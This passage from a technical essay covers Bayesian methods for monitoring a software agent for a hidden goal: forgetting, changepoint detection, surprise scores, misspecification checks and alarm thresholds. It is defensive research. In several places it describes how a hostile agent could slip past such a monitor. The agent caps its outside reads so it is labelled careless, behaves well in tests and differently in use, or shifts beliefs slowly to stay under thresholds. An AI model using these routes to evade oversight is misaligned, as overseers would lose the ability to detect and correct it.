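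Windows also produce a false signal when an old read drops out, because the beliefs shift back even though the agent has done nothing unusual. With a window of 5, the read that scored 0.64 bits when it entered scores another 0.34 bits when it leaves. The observer can prevent this by removing the oldest observation first and then scoring only the effect of the new one.

Liakoni and colleagues tested a softer version, the leaky integrator, which gradually reduces the weight of older observations. A fixed leak could not perform well both just after a change and during the stable period that followed. A fast leak adapts quickly but loses useful evidence when nothing is changing, while a slow leak keeps that evidence but adapts slowly. Choosing the length of a window involves the same tradeoff.

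### Goals that switch

Forgetting crudely treats each change in the agent as a new draw from the starting prior. That prior gives Model A a probability of 0.90, so nine changes in ten lead to Model A, even if the agent already follows it. With c = 0.01, an agent that follows Model A is therefore assumed to leave it only about once in 1,000 steps, while an agent that follows Model C returns to Model A about once in 110 steps.

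A transition matrix lets the engineer set these probabilities separately. Its entry H(j, i) is the probability that an agent now following model j will follow model i at the next step. Before each observation, the observer calculates:

P(i at the next step) = Σ H(j, i) × P(j now)

The sum runs over all the models j, and Bayes' rule then applies as usual. A Markov chain is a process whose next state depends only on its present one. Forgetting is the special case in which every model has the same probability c of a fresh draw from the starting prior.

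Yin, Lu and Mou (2025) use such a matrix in *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* to predict where a moving robot will go. They point out that most Bayesian methods in their field assume one fixed goal and fail when the target replans or tries to deceive the observer. They calculate likelihoods with a softmax formula and learn its reliability parameter together with the goal, so the observer can distinguish a target that has changed destination from one that is wandering.

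The method was tested in 500 simulated trials and on real flying and four-legged robots. It ran about 547 times a second and predicted movements significantly better than methods that adapted only partly or not at all. This is evidence that the method improves forecasts, not that it reduces false alarms.

For the software agent, the engineer could set the matrix so that an agent with another goal never returns to its task by itself. Suspicion would then fall only when the evidence lowers it. But allowing changes in the other direction can bring back false alarms. Suppose the engineer drops Model B and gives Model A a probability of 0.005 per step of turning permanently into Model C. A single slip after a long quiet run then scores 0.68 bits, and false alarms again come once in 50 steps. Yin and colleagues criticise forgetting because someone has to tune its speed, but the matrix needs even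 more numbers, six for three models.

### Run lengths: when did the agent change?

Forgetting shows which model the agent probably follows now but not since when. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, answer that question with a probability for every possible run length, which is the number of observations since the last change point. After each new observation x, either the current run continues or a new one is about to begin:

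continue: P(r + 1, all data) = P(r, earlier data) × P(x | run of length r) × (1 − H)

restart: P(0, all data) = Σ P(r, earlier data) × P(x | run of length r) × H

Here P(x | run of length r) is the forecast for x based only on the data in that run. H is the hazard, the probability of a change at this point. H may depend on the run's length, but if a change is equally likely at every step and changes come λ steps apart on average, H is always 1/λ. Dividing each result by the sum of all the results gives the probability of each run length.

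With a constant hazard, the probability of run length zero is always exactly 1/λ, whatever the agent has just done, because both lines contain the same forecasts. A monitor that tracks only this probability would never raise an alarm. The evidence of a change appears a few steps later, when probability shifts from long runs to short ones.

If the software agent makes three reads in a row after a long quiet period, then with λ = 100 the probability that the run containing the latest read began at the first read or later is 2% after one read, 17% after two and 45% after three. The beliefs about the models are the same as with forgetting at c = 0.01, because the two methods assume the same kind of change. The run lengths also give an estimate of when the change happened, which an investigator can use to decide how far back to search the logs.

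The full method needs more memory and computation with every step. Adams and MacKay suggest discarding run lengths whose combined probability is tiny, such as 0.0001, which keeps the average memory and computation per step constant. They tried the method on borehole measurements, share prices from 1972 to 1975, and the dates of coal mining disasters. In the borehole data, the estimated run length fell to zero where the rock changed abruptly.

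These demonstrations don't measure how often the method reports a change that never happened. According to *Distributed Consensus Algorithm for Decision-Making in Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandit* (2023), earlier research on Bayesian change-point detection seldom analysed the false alarm rate or the detection delay. A modified version that restarts after a detection has proven limits on both. *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2023) extends the restarted method to decision problems that change over time and derives an upper bound on the detection delay that holds with a probability chosen in advance.

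*A Note on Online Change Point Detection* (2020) gives a stricter guarantee for a non-Bayesian method. If no change ever happens, the detector has a probability of at least 1 − α of never raising a false alarm, where the user chooses α. Its detection delay is still close to the shortest any method could achieve. A monitor with constant forgetting and a fixed alarm level can't offer the same guarantee against false alarms, because if it raises one every 800 steps on average, it is bound to raise one eventually.

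### Bayes factor surprise

Forgetting changes the beliefs and keeps KL divergence as the score. Another response to fading is to change the score. Liakoni and colleagues ask how much better the starting prior predicted an observation than the current beliefs did:

Bayes factor surprise = P(x | starting prior) / P(x | current beliefs)

A value above 1 means the observer would have predicted the event better if it had forgotten everything it had learned. The measure doesn't fade as observations accumulate. After 50 ordinary steps without forgetting, an outside read has a Bayes factor surprise of 0.046 / 0.020 = 2.3, even though its Bayesian surprise is 0.00007 bits.

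It also determines how fast the observer should learn. Liakoni and colleagues prove that exact updating, for an agent that may change with probability c at each step, is a weighted average:

new beliefs = (1 − γ) × integrated beliefs + γ × reset beliefs

γ = m × S / (1 + m × S), with m = c / (1 − c)

S is the Bayes factor surprise. The integrated beliefs come from applying Bayes' rule to the current beliefs, and the reset beliefs from applying it to the starting prior, as if the latest observation were the only one. The result is identical to forgetting, and the formula shows that the observer discards more of the past when an event is more probable under the starting prior relative to the current beliefs. For the first read after a long quiet run with c = 0.01, γ is 2.2%.

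The measure works badly as an alarm in the running example. The current beliefs always give a read a probability of at least 0.02, so the score can't exceed 2.3. A lone slip after a quiet run already scores 2.2, so an alarm level of 2 would produce a false alarm at nearly every isolated slip. A second read in a row scores only 1.4 and a third 0.28, because by then the current beliefs predict reads better than the starting prior does. The measure tests only for a change at the current step, so it can't accumulate evidence for a change a few steps earlier.

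A more even starting prior raises the maximum score. With one third of the probability on each model, a read could score up to 13.7, but a single slip would still score nearly as much as the first sign of a real change.

### Confidence-corrected surprise

Faraji, Preuschoff and Gerstner (2016), in *Balancing New Against Old Information*, start from a different objection, that neither surprisal nor Bayesian surprise captures how committed someone is to a belief. For example, a green BMW in the next parking space surprises a driver only if they expected something else, such as the small red car parked there every morning.

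Their main example is the choice of a new chief executive from four candidates. One colleague firmly favours the first candidate, and another has no opinion. Both give the second candidate a probability of 25%. If that candidate wins, the surprisal is the same for both, but Faraji and colleagues want a measure that gives the committed colleague a higher score. They define:

confidence-corrected surprise = KL(current beliefs || scaled likelihoods)

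The scaled likelihoods are the likelihoods of the observation under each model, divided by their sum so that they add up to one. They are the posterior of a naive observer who considered all the models equally probable beforehand. Since the formula doesn't need the new posterior, an observer can calculate the score before updating.

This measure grows as the observer gains experience. An outside read scores 4.45 bits under the starting prior and 5.36 bits once the observer is certain of Model A. The next table compares three scores after a long quiet run, with forgetting at c = 0.01.

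| Observation | Bayesian surprise, in bits | Bayes factor surprise | Confidence-corrected surprise, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step | 0.0002 | 0.97 | 1.12 |
| First read | 0.11 | 2.22 | 5.31 |
| Second read in a row | 0.97 | 1.40 | 4.86 |
| Third read in a row | 1.05 | 0.28 | 2.28 |
| Deleted log instead of a first read | 0 | 1 | 1.55 |

Only Bayesian surprise is higher for the second and third reads than for the first. It can therefore distinguish a persistent change from a single slip, but it needs one more step to do so. The other two scores are highest at the first read, and a harmless agent makes a single such read once in 50 steps. An alarm set at, say, 3 bits of confidence-corrected surprise would go off at each of those slips.

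The deleted log scores above an ordinary step on the confidence-corrected measure, because evidence that favours no model still conflicts with a firm opinion. This is an advantage over Bayesian surprise, although the difference is small. Like the drop in entropy, the measure has the drawback that its score depends on how the observer lists the models. If an observer who is certain of Model A lists it twice, a read scores 4.39 bits instead of 5.36.

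Faraji and colleagues also use the measure to control learning. Their rule multiplies the likelihood raised to the power γ by the old belief raised to the power 1 − γ, and γ increases with surprise. They tested it on the task of estimating an average that jumps about once in 15 steps. The rule beat every fixed learning rate and came close to an approximate Bayesian method that had to be given the jump frequency. It fell further behind that method when jumps were rare, because it kept reacting to noise between jumps. This overreaction would produce false alarms in a monitor of a mostly stable agent.

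### Mutual Information Surprise

The most recent proposal, from 2025, gives up on scoring single observations. *Mutual Information Surprise* considers a system that turns inputs into outputs and asks whether new data have changed how well the inputs predict the outputs. The measure of that is mutual information, the average number of bits or nats that knowing the input reveals about the output. With n old observations and m new ones, the score is:

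MIS = estimated mutual information from all n + m observations − estimate from the first n

A high score means that the system has suddenly become more predictable, and a low one means that learning has stalled or that noise has increased. If the true mutual information hasn't changed, the score should lie within this range, in nats, with probability at least 1 − ρ:

log(m + n) − log n ± √(2m × log(2/ρ)) × log(m + n) / (m + n)

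For 100 old observations, 20 new ones and ρ = 0.1, the range is −0.25 to 0.62. The proof assumes that the old observations are representative and far outnumber the new ones, and that there are far more possible inputs and outputs than old observations.

The researchers first tried the score on a toy system whose output is the last digit of the input. After 100 initial samples, they continued in six ways, and the score behaved as they had predicted in all six:

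- It stayed in range during normal exploration of new inputs.
- It fell below the range when they repeated one input 100 times, and when they replaced the outputs with random digits.
- It rose above the range when they sampled only inputs far from earlier ones, when they removed noise from the outputs, and when a new region produced new output values.

Surprisal and Bayesian surprise, calculated for single observations, mostly fluctuated without a clear pattern. But the "Bayesian surprise" in this comparison was postdictive surprise, computed from one flexible model's forecasts, so the test provides little evidence about an observer who weighs several candidate models. The toy system also has only ten or twenty possible outputs, which violates one of the proof's assumptions, so the researchers had to adjust the centre of the range.

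A second test simulated a pollution map of 50 by 50 cells over 450 time steps, with a new pollution source every 50 steps. Mobile sensors took ten samples per step. The test compared four established ways of choosing where to sample, with and without a supervisor that used the new score to adjust the sampling and discard outdated data.

| Sampling method | Error alone | Error with the new score | Error with cumulative surprisal |
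|---|---|---|---|
| Reacting to surprisal | 6.64 | 1.60 | 19.98 |
| Reacting to postdictive surprise | 2.79 | 0.87 | 14.78 |
| Clustering and entropy | 2.02 | 1.53 | 75.63 |
| Disagreement between models | 2.07 | 1.49 | 35.67 |

The supervisor reduced the error by between 24% and 76%. The original methods did worse than the supervised ones even when they were given 25 samples per step instead of ten. The last column shows another supervisor, which added up surprisal and discarded all the old data whenever the total passed 2.3 nats. It triggered constantly and left too little data.

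A running total of surprisal was bound to fail as a baseline because it keeps growing even when nothing is wrong. If an agent followed Model A perfectly, the total would reach 2.3 nats in about 23 steps on average, even if the observer already knew that Model A was correct. A fairer baseline would have subtracted the observer's expected surprisal.

Setting ρ = 0.1 also doesn't guarantee that the new score's overall false alarm rate stays below 10%. The 10% limit applies to one comparison between old and new data, but the supervisor makes many because it tries different dividing points between them at each step. The chance of at least one false alarm could therefore be much higher, although the formula is conservative and the true rate for a single comparison may be well below 10%.

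The supervisor never reacts to a single observation, because one result isn't enough to tell whether it is informative or a mistake. This protects it against isolated slips but makes it unsuitable for acts that need an immediate response. It also needs a record of the situation before each action as input. The software agent's log records only what the agent did, so an engineer would have to start recording which files and instructions the agent could see at every step.

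## When none of the candidate models is right

Forgetting and transition matrices allow the agent to change, but only from one model on the observer's list to another. A real agent may follow none of them, which statisticians call misspecification. This can't be detected from the posterior, which only compares the candidate models with each other. The probabilities always add up to 1, so even if every model predicts badly, the least bad one still ends up with nearly all the probability. If the list has just one model, that model keeps a probability of 1 and the Bayesian surprise is zero at every step, whatever the agent does.

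### Becoming sure of a wrong model

Suppose the software agent makes outside reads on 35% of its steps, which matches none of the three models. After 100 steps, 35 of them reads, the observer gives Model B a probability of 0.9997. One more read then produces a KL divergence of only 0.0006 bits, compared with 1.23 bits for a read at the start. The signal is now close to zero and the observer is almost certain that the agent is careless, even though Model B predicted 20 reads rather than 35.

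Model B wins because its predictions come closest to what the agent really does. The measure of closeness is again KL divergence, but here it compares probabilities of the next step instead of beliefs about models, with the agent's true probabilities first:

KL(agent || B) = 0.35 × log₂ (0.35 / 0.2) + 0.65 × log₂ (0.65 / 0.8) = 0.088 bits

An observer who relies on Model B instead of the true rate incurs an average of 0.088 bits of extra surprisal per step, compared with 0.183 bits for Model C and 1.060 bits for Model A. Each step therefore shifts the log odds between B and C by an average of 0.183 − 0.088 = 0.095 bits in favour of B, and the observer's certainty in B keeps growing for as long as the agent runs.

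Any rate of outside reads between 8.1% and 38.7% leads to Model B in the same way. Model B's predictions are the closest to the agent's behavior, but the agent may have different motives. For example, an agent that pursues another goal but limits its outside reads to 35% of steps is labeled "careless".

*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves that, for very large families of models, the posterior concentrates near the models with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, among those the prior allows. Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, give the version for a list of separate models. This version requires every model to have nonzero prior probability, the divergences to be finite, and one model to be closer to the truth than all the others.

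The last condition matters for a monitor. If the agent's rate is exactly at the boundary of 38.7%, Models B and C are equally close and the log odds between them follow a random walk. After 1,000 steps, the log odds are typically tens of bits from where they started, so the observer is usually almost certain of one of the two models, but which one is random.

These theorems also assume independent observations from a single distribution. In *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013) use examples to show that the usual condition on the prior isn't always enough, and they offer a preliminary extension to independent observations whose distribution varies. This extension doesn't cover most real agents, because each step they take depends on earlier ones.

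### Relative fit and absolute fit

A model can beat its rivals and still predict the data badly. *Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I* compares two hypotheses about a success rate. One fixes the rate at some value, and the other puts it below that value, with all lower rates equally probable. If all n trials succeed, the evidence favours the fixed value by n + 1 to 1, whatever the value is. With the rate fixed at 0.2, ten outside reads in ten steps favour that model by 11 to 1, even though their probability under it is about one in ten million.

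*Cellular connectomes as arbiters of local circuit models in the cerebral cortex* compared models of how nerve cells connect, using simulated wiring generated from one of the models, and then deliberately left that model out of the candidates. The posterior concentrated on one or two of the remaining models rather than spreading evenly over them. Almost all the models that ended with zero probability were among those least similar to the missing one.

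A rejection is therefore more trustworthy than an endorsement. An observer who sees 35 reads in 100 steps is right to reject Model A, whether or not the true model is on the list. It would be a mistake, though, to conclude that the agent follows Model B.

### Models with a prior of zero

A model that the engineer never thought of has, in effect, a prior of zero, which no evidence can raise. A Model D with the correct rate of 0.35 would gain 0.088 bits per step on Model B and, even with a prior of one in a million, overtake it after about 185 steps.

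Rounding can also turn a small probability into zero. Ordinary 64-bit arithmetic can't represent positive numbers much smaller than 10⁻³²³. If a program without forgetting stores plain probabilities and the agent follows Model A, Model C's probability rounds to zero after about 900 steps. From then on, the monitor can't recognise Model C, however the agent behaves. Storing logarithms of the probabilities avoids this. *Identifying and Tracking Switching, Non-Stationary Opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) instead adds a small positive number to keep every belief above zero. Neither method helps with a model that was never on the list.

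### Comparing predictions with what happened

The simplest check of absolute fit is to count outside reads. If Model B is correct, 100 steps should contain about 20 of them, and a count of 35 or more would occur only about one time in 3,000. An observer who counts 35 can therefore reject Model B without having an alternative in mind. The same proportion in a short record is much weaker evidence, because seven or more reads in 20 steps would occur about 9% of the time under Model B.

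A posterior predictive check compares data with the posterior's forecasts. *The FDA's adoption of Bayesian methodology*, a paper about the US medicines regulator, recommends such checks for clinical trials, where a wrong model can make the posterior overconfident. It also recommends trying other reasonable models and validating the results on independent data.

A wrong model can predict the right total, so comparing totals may not reveal the error. For example, an agent that takes 80 ordinary steps and then makes 20 outside reads in a row matches Model B's predicted total exactly. Counting pairs of successive outside reads reveals the error, because Model B predicts about four such pairs in 100 steps and this agent produces 19.

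### A hypothesis test for behaviour

Counting is harder when a model's predictions change with every step. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, designed a test for this case. It works as follows:

1. At each step, the observer draws an imaginary action from the hypothesis. These actions form a record of what the agent might have done if the hypothesis were correct.
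2. The observer scores the real record and the imaginary one for how well they fit the hypothesis, and averages the difference between the scores over the steps so far.
3. The observer draws N more imaginary records and calculates the same difference for each, which shows how large it tends to be when the hypothesis is correct.
4. The observer fits a curve to these N differences. The height of the curve at the real difference, divided by its height at the peak, serves as the p-value, a measure of how compatible the data are with the hypothesis. In the experiments, a value below 0.01 led to rejection.

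The fitted curve is a skew-normal distribution, a bell curve that can lean to one side. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy proved that the differences eventually follow an ordinary bell curve if the scores are bounded, but early in an interaction their distribution can lean heavily. The test fits the shape during the interaction, so it doesn't need a hand-picked threshold for each score.

They tried three scores, alone and combined:

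- The ratio score divides the probability of the observed action by that of the most probable action.
- The gap score is one minus the average gap between the probability of the observed action and that of an action drawn from the hypothesis.
- The frequency score measures the overlap between the observed frequencies of the actions and the average predicted ones.

Under Model B, an ordinary step has a ratio score of 1 and an outside read has a score of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The average score should be 0.85 if Model B is correct, but it is 0.74 for the agent that reads on 35% of steps. This gap remains as the record grows, while the random variation around it shrinks.

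The first experiments used agents that drew each action from a new random probability distribution. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy simulated 1,000 interactions of 10,000 steps each, half with a correct hypothesis and half with a wrong one, and repeated this for agents with 2, 10 and 20 possible actions. Accuracy, the share of steps at which the test was correct, was often close to 100%.

The exception was the frequency score on its own, which almost never exposed a wrong hypothesis, because the random probabilities average out and any two such agents eventually have the same overall frequencies. Adding either of the other scores solved the problem, although adding the gap score required much more evidence when there were many actions. The test also needed little computation. Fifty imaginary records were enough, ten still gave about 90% accuracy, and a step with 20 actions and 100 records took less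 than 10 milliseconds.

The results were weaker for agents that react to the other player. The experiments reused the games and generated types from the study of starting priors. The test generally accepted correct hypotheses but had mixed success at rejecting wrong ones. Some wrong hypotheses differed from the truth only in situations that never came up. Accuracy improved significantly when the other player moved at random and so explored more situations, especially for decision-tree agents. It stayed fairly low for neural networks, some of which were formally different but gave almost the same probabilities to every action.

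Passing the test therefore shows only that a model has fitted the agent's behavior in the situations seen so far. The observer can also apply the test to its whole forecast, since, as Albrecht and colleagues point out, a mixture of models weighted by the posterior is itself a single hypothesis. This version is more useful for a monitor because it tests whether the candidate models together can account for the agent.

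### Alignment Monitoring

Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Monitoring*, instead estimate how well a model predicts. "Alignment" here means the fit between a model and the system it describes, not the values of an AI. Their monitor scores each prediction and reports an interval for the average expected score so far. With a probability chosen in advance, such as 95%, the interval contains that average at every step, even if the run never ends. The method doesn't assume that the system stays the same or that its steps are independent. It requires only that the score is bounded and that the system's true probabilities are fixed before the prediction is made.

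One of their scores is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes, counted as 1 for the event that occurred and 0 for the rest. Lower is better. Model B scores 1.28 on an outside read and 0.08 on an ordinary step, so it averages 0.50 on the agent that makes outside reads on 35% of steps.

The average score alone doesn't show whether the model is wrong. A perfect model of an agent that tosses a coin at every step also scores 0.50, because nobody can predict a coin toss any better. The interval therefore bounds the quality of the predictions rather than the distance between the model and the agent, and the observer needs another score to compare it with. One such score is 0.32, the average Model B would get if it were correct. With 95% confidence, the interval for this agent typically excludes 0.32 after nearly 400 steps. That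 is slow compared with the count of 35 reads in 100 steps, but the count is a single check at a time fixed in advance, whereas the interval's guarantee covers a monitor that checks after every step.

Henzinger and colleagues address this problem with a second monitor, which compares the model with a reference model. They tested it on eight standard systems from a collection used in software verification, with runs of up to 1,000 steps. When they made probable transitions improbable and improbable ones probable, the monitor detected that the altered model was worse than every reference, including one that gave all states equal probability, after an average of 29 to 78 observations. Smaller errors were harder to detect. When they only added some noise to the model, the monitor couldn't distinguish it from the true system within 1,000 steps in three of the eight cases.

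The choice of score can determine which model ranks higher. For the agent that reads on 35% of steps, Model B and a coin toss have exactly the same average Brier score, so any difference this monitor measures between them is due to chance. By KL divergence, the coin toss is closer to the agent, at 0.066 bits against 0.088 for Model B.

A weighted version lets an engineer weight some errors more heavily than others. In one example, a system was supposed to stay within a group of safe states, and the engineers gave departures from that group the most weight. The weighted monitor detected the faulty model earlier than the unweighted monitor did, even though its interval narrowed more slowly. For the software agent, an engineer could give errors about outside reads more weight than errors about which ordinary step comes next.

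### A catch-all hypothesis

Another remedy is to add a model called "something else" to the list. Its prior is a guess, like the other models' priors, but Bayes' rule also requires a likelihood, and "something else" makes no definite prediction, so we can't calculate one.

The easiest choice is to treat every action as equally probable. With only two kinds of step, the catch-all gives an outside read a probability of 0.5, so it models an agent that chooses between the two at random. It eventually has the highest posterior probability if the agent's true rate of outside reads is between about 34% and 55%. At any other rate, one of the three original models does. The probability that the catch-all gives an outside read also depends on how the observer labels steps. If the observer divides ordinary steps into nine kinds, the same rule gives an outside read a probability of 0.1.

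A better catch-all starts by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally probable and is updated as the record grows. After N steps with k reads, it assigns a probability of (k + 1) / (N + 2) to the next step being a read. Suppose the observer moves 0.01 of prior probability from Model A to this catch-all. After 100 steps with 35 reads, the catch-all has a probability of 0.87 and Model B has the remaining 0.13. If there are 20 reads instead, the evidence favours Model B over the catch-all by about ten to one, because the catch-all spread its probability over many rates that turned out to be wrong.

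This solves the problem when the candidate models have the wrong rates, but not when they miss a pattern, such as reads that come in bursts. The catch-all also describes the agent's behavior without explaining it, so an observer who learns that "something else" is probable still doesn't know whether the agent is harmless. A monitor should treat that result as a reason for a person to investigate.

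Albrecht and colleagues recommend something similar for programs that act on their beliefs. In their example, a program completes its task if it makes the same move as another player, who alternates between left and right, starting with left. The only type on the program's list also alternates but starts with right, so the program picks the wrong move every time, even though it always predicts success. If the list also contains a model that learns from the other player's moves, the beliefs gradually shift to that model and the program completes the task. With a different pair of wrong types, though, the program succeeds almost at once.

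### Unknown opponents in repeated games

Some game-playing programs build a new model when the old ones fail. BPR+, by Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, keeps a list of opponent strategies and calculates how probable its recent rewards were under each one. If the average probability over the last seven rounds is below 0.8 for every strategy on the list, BPR+ treats the opponent's strategy as new, explores for some rounds, and adds the new strategy to the list.

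BPR+ was tested on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. The program started with models of two strategies: Tit-for-Tat, which copies the other player's last move, and Pavlov, which cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round. After 100 rounds the opponent switched to Bully, which always defects. The program's beliefs began to swing back and forth, it detected that the strategy was new, and by about round 160 it had learned the best response. When Bully returned at round 300, the program identified it in about three rounds.

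The rule suits these strategies because they are deterministic. Model B would fail it even if it were correct, because it would then give the observed actions an average probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. For a less predictable agent, a monitor has to compare each model's score with the score expected if that model were correct. Seven steps are too few to distinguish a rate of 20% from one of 35%.

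BPR+ also had to keep making exploratory moves to detect some changes in its opponent's strategy. Against Bully, BPR+ learns to defect. If the opponent then switches to Tit-for-Tat, the opponent copies those defections and looks just like Bully. BPR+ scored an average of 1.67 per round with exploration, out of a possible 2.0, but only 0.99 without it because it failed to detect this switch.

*Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2018) uses the program's own win rate instead. The program has a good response to every known strategy, so if it keeps losing, the opponent is probably doing something new. Using a longer record of games makes detection more accurate but slower. In a simulated soccer game and a chasing game, the program quickly detected an opponent's switch to an unknown strategy after 200 rounds. An older program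 that could only choose among known strategies failed to adapt.

Yang and colleagues prove that their program identifies the opponent's strategy with certainty in the long run, but the proof covers only strategies already in the program's library. The win rate reveals a new strategy only if it makes the program lose. Relying on the win rate is reasonable in a game, but a safety monitor needs to detect an agent with an unfamiliar aim before it does damage.

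### Likelihoods fitted on test runs

Engineers who monitor an AI model may estimate the likelihoods from test runs because those are the records they have. The model may behave differently in use, either because real tasks differ from the tests or because it can detect when it is being tested. Henzinger and colleagues warn more generally that data from a simulator may not represent reality, so a model learned from that data can be wrong from the start.

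The error can make a harmless agent look bad. Suppose the rate of 0.02 in Model A comes from short, tidy test tasks, and the same agent makes outside reads on 10% of steps in real work because real folders are messier. The posterior then moves towards Model B, which on average overtakes Model A after about 50 steps. The observer now thinks the agent is careless, even though its aims haven't changed.

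A list with no correct model can also hide a dangerous agent. Suppose the engineers fit Model C to agents they know have another goal, but those agents behave well during tests and make outside reads on only 3% of steps. In use, such an agent makes outside reads on 60% of steps. Model B is now the closest match, so the observer concludes that the agent is careless and the Bayesian surprise fades, even though Model C was made for this kind of agent.

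A check of absolute fit would catch both errors. Under Model A, ten or more reads in 100 steps would occur about one time in 30,000, and a rate of 60% is far outside what Model B predicts. But the check can't tell messy folders from a hidden goal, so someone has to read the records to find out why the fit is poor. It also can't detect an agent that behaves in use just as it did in the tests until a rare opportunity arises.

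Engineers can reduce the mismatch by refitting the models to records from real use, but they have to decide which records show normal behaviour. If an agent misbehaved in records they take to be normal, refitting raises Model A's rate of outside reads and builds the misbehaviour into the monitor's baseline.

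## Setting an alarm on belief change

Even when an observer's candidate models fit the agent, the observer has to choose a threshold above which a reading calls for a response. It has to be low enough to catch a change without wasting responders' time on false alarms. The right threshold also depends on which signal the observer watches.

### Three signals

Belief change can produce three different signals:

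- Surprise per step is the KL divergence of the newest posterior from the one just before it.
- The running sum adds up these readings.
- Divergence from a frozen baseline compares the current beliefs with a copy that the observer saved at an earlier moment.

The three can differ enormously. In the earlier example without forgetting, a run of outside reads followed 50 ordinary steps. This time the observer saves a copy of its beliefs just before the first of ten outside reads, which move it from near certainty in Model A to near certainty in Model B.

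| Reads in a row | Surprise at this step, in bits | Running sum of the reads, in bits | Divergence from the frozen belief, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |
| 3 | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 3.9 |
| 6 | 0.85 | 1.4 | 13.3 |
| 7 | 0.23 | 1.6 | 17.4 |
| 10 | 0.0003 | 1.7 | 18.1 |

The same swing is 1.7 bits when summed step by step and 18 bits when measured against the frozen belief. Many small KL divergences add up to much less than one large one, so the running sum depends on how abruptly the beliefs moved. When repeated steps of one kind move the observer fully from one model to another, the sum is about half the log ratio of that step's likelihoods under the two models. For outside reads that is ½ × log₂ 10 = 1.66 bits, however long the quiet run was. Ordinary steps are weaker evidence, so a complete swing back from Model B to Model A adds only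 0.15 bits. An agent that shifts the observer's beliefs slowly therefore adds little to the running sum.

The frozen baseline has a different weakness, because the divergence measured against it depends on when the observer saved the copy. If the observer becomes certain of Model B, the divergence is 3.6 bits from the starting prior, 18 bits from the beliefs after 50 quiet steps, and 150 bits from those after 500. A threshold for this signal is therefore meaningful only if the save time is also specified.

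### The entropy budget

The running sum has one attractive property. If the candidate models and the starting prior are right and the agent doesn't change, the sum has a known limit on average. The derivation takes three steps:

1. As with Lindley's measure, the expected Bayesian surprise at every step equals the expected fall in entropy.
2. Adding up the falls over N steps cancels all the entropies in between. Only the first and the last remain, so the expected total surprise is H(starting prior) minus the expected H(beliefs after N steps). This difference is the mutual information between the model and the data.
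3. Entropy is never negative, so the expected total can't exceed H(starting prior).

For the software agent, the limit is 0.54 bits, however long the observer watches. The first step uses 0.065 bits of this on average, which leaves at most 0.476 bits for all later steps combined.

In *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, Frankel and Kamenica (2019) call a measure of information and a measure of uncertainty "coupled" if the expected information always equals the expected fall in uncertainty. KL divergence is coupled with entropy, and squared distance with a form of variance, but no metric on beliefs equals the value of information in any decision problem. Forgetting removes the limit that initial entropy places on total expected KL divergence, because it adds uncertainty to the beliefs at every step.

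Markov's inequality converts an average into an alarm threshold. A quantity that is never negative has at most a 1/k chance of reaching k times its average. The total surprise therefore has at most a 5% chance of reaching 0.54 / 0.05 = 10.8 bits over a run of any length.

The guarantee covers agents drawn at random from the starting prior, including some that were careless or hostile all along. For agents that follow Model A, the average total can be as high as 0.54 / 0.90 = 0.60 bits, so a 5% guarantee needs a threshold of 12 bits.

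Neither threshold helps here. The shift from Model A to Model B adds 1.7 bits to the sum. If the agent keeps reading, the observer eventually shifts from Model B to Model C, which adds another 0.8 bits. The total levels off near 2.5 bits, so a monitor with a threshold of 10.8 bits never raises an alarm while the agent only reads files it has no reason to open. Measuring from a baseline frozen at the starting prior wouldn't reach that threshold either, because the divergence can't exceed 5.64 bits.

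The observer can tighten the limit by starting a new sum later. The expected surprise from any moment on is at most the entropy at that moment, which is 0.00007 bits after 50 quiet steps. The 5% threshold is then 0.0014 bits, and the sum passes it at the third read in a row. But each new sum adds another 5% chance of a false alarm, so an observer who starts one every few steps no longer has the 5% guarantee.

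Markov's inequality is so loose because it assumes nothing about how the totals are spread around their average. To get a usable threshold, the observer has to run the monitor on agents known to behave normally, record the highest reading from each run, and set the threshold so that few runs reach it. This takes a fair amount of data. Even if a threshold chosen beforehand raises no alarm in 59 normal runs, the observer can be only 95% confident that fewer than one normal run in 20 would set it off. As with fitted likelihoods, the threshold may not carry over from tests to real use.

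### Excess belief movement

Economists use the same equality to test the person who holds the beliefs. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) start from someone's stated probabilities for an event, such as an election result, without knowing what evidence the person saw. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in the probability p, and uncertainty as p(1 − p). For anyone who updates correctly from a correct prior, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, whatever the evidence was. They note that the equality also holds when movement is measured by summed KL divergences and uncertainty by entropy.

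Expected movement is also bounded in their version. If the starting probability of "not A" is 0.1, the bound is 0.09, and Markov's inequality gives a 5% cutoff of 1.8. A bound on the variance lowers the cutoff to 1.64. The swing after 50 quiet steps has a squared movement of only 0.36, so this version misses it too. A sum of absolute changes would have no such cutoff, because for any figure the observer chose, some pattern of evidence would almost always push a perfectly rational observer's total above it.

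Augenblick and Rabin use a more informative measure, the difference between movement and the fall in uncertainty, which should average zero. Over the 50 quiet steps and the ten reads, the software agent's observer moves by 1.68 bits in total but ends only 0.54 bits more certain than it started, a difference of 1.14 bits. One run is weak evidence, because the difference varies a lot by chance. The test pools many belief histories, and the recommended minimum is a total squared movement of 3.

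Among more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events, movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty by 20% on average. For an algorithm that predicts baseball games, movement was slightly smaller than the fall in uncertainty. For prices on a large betting exchange, the two were close to equal after the researchers removed rapid changes that looked like noise.

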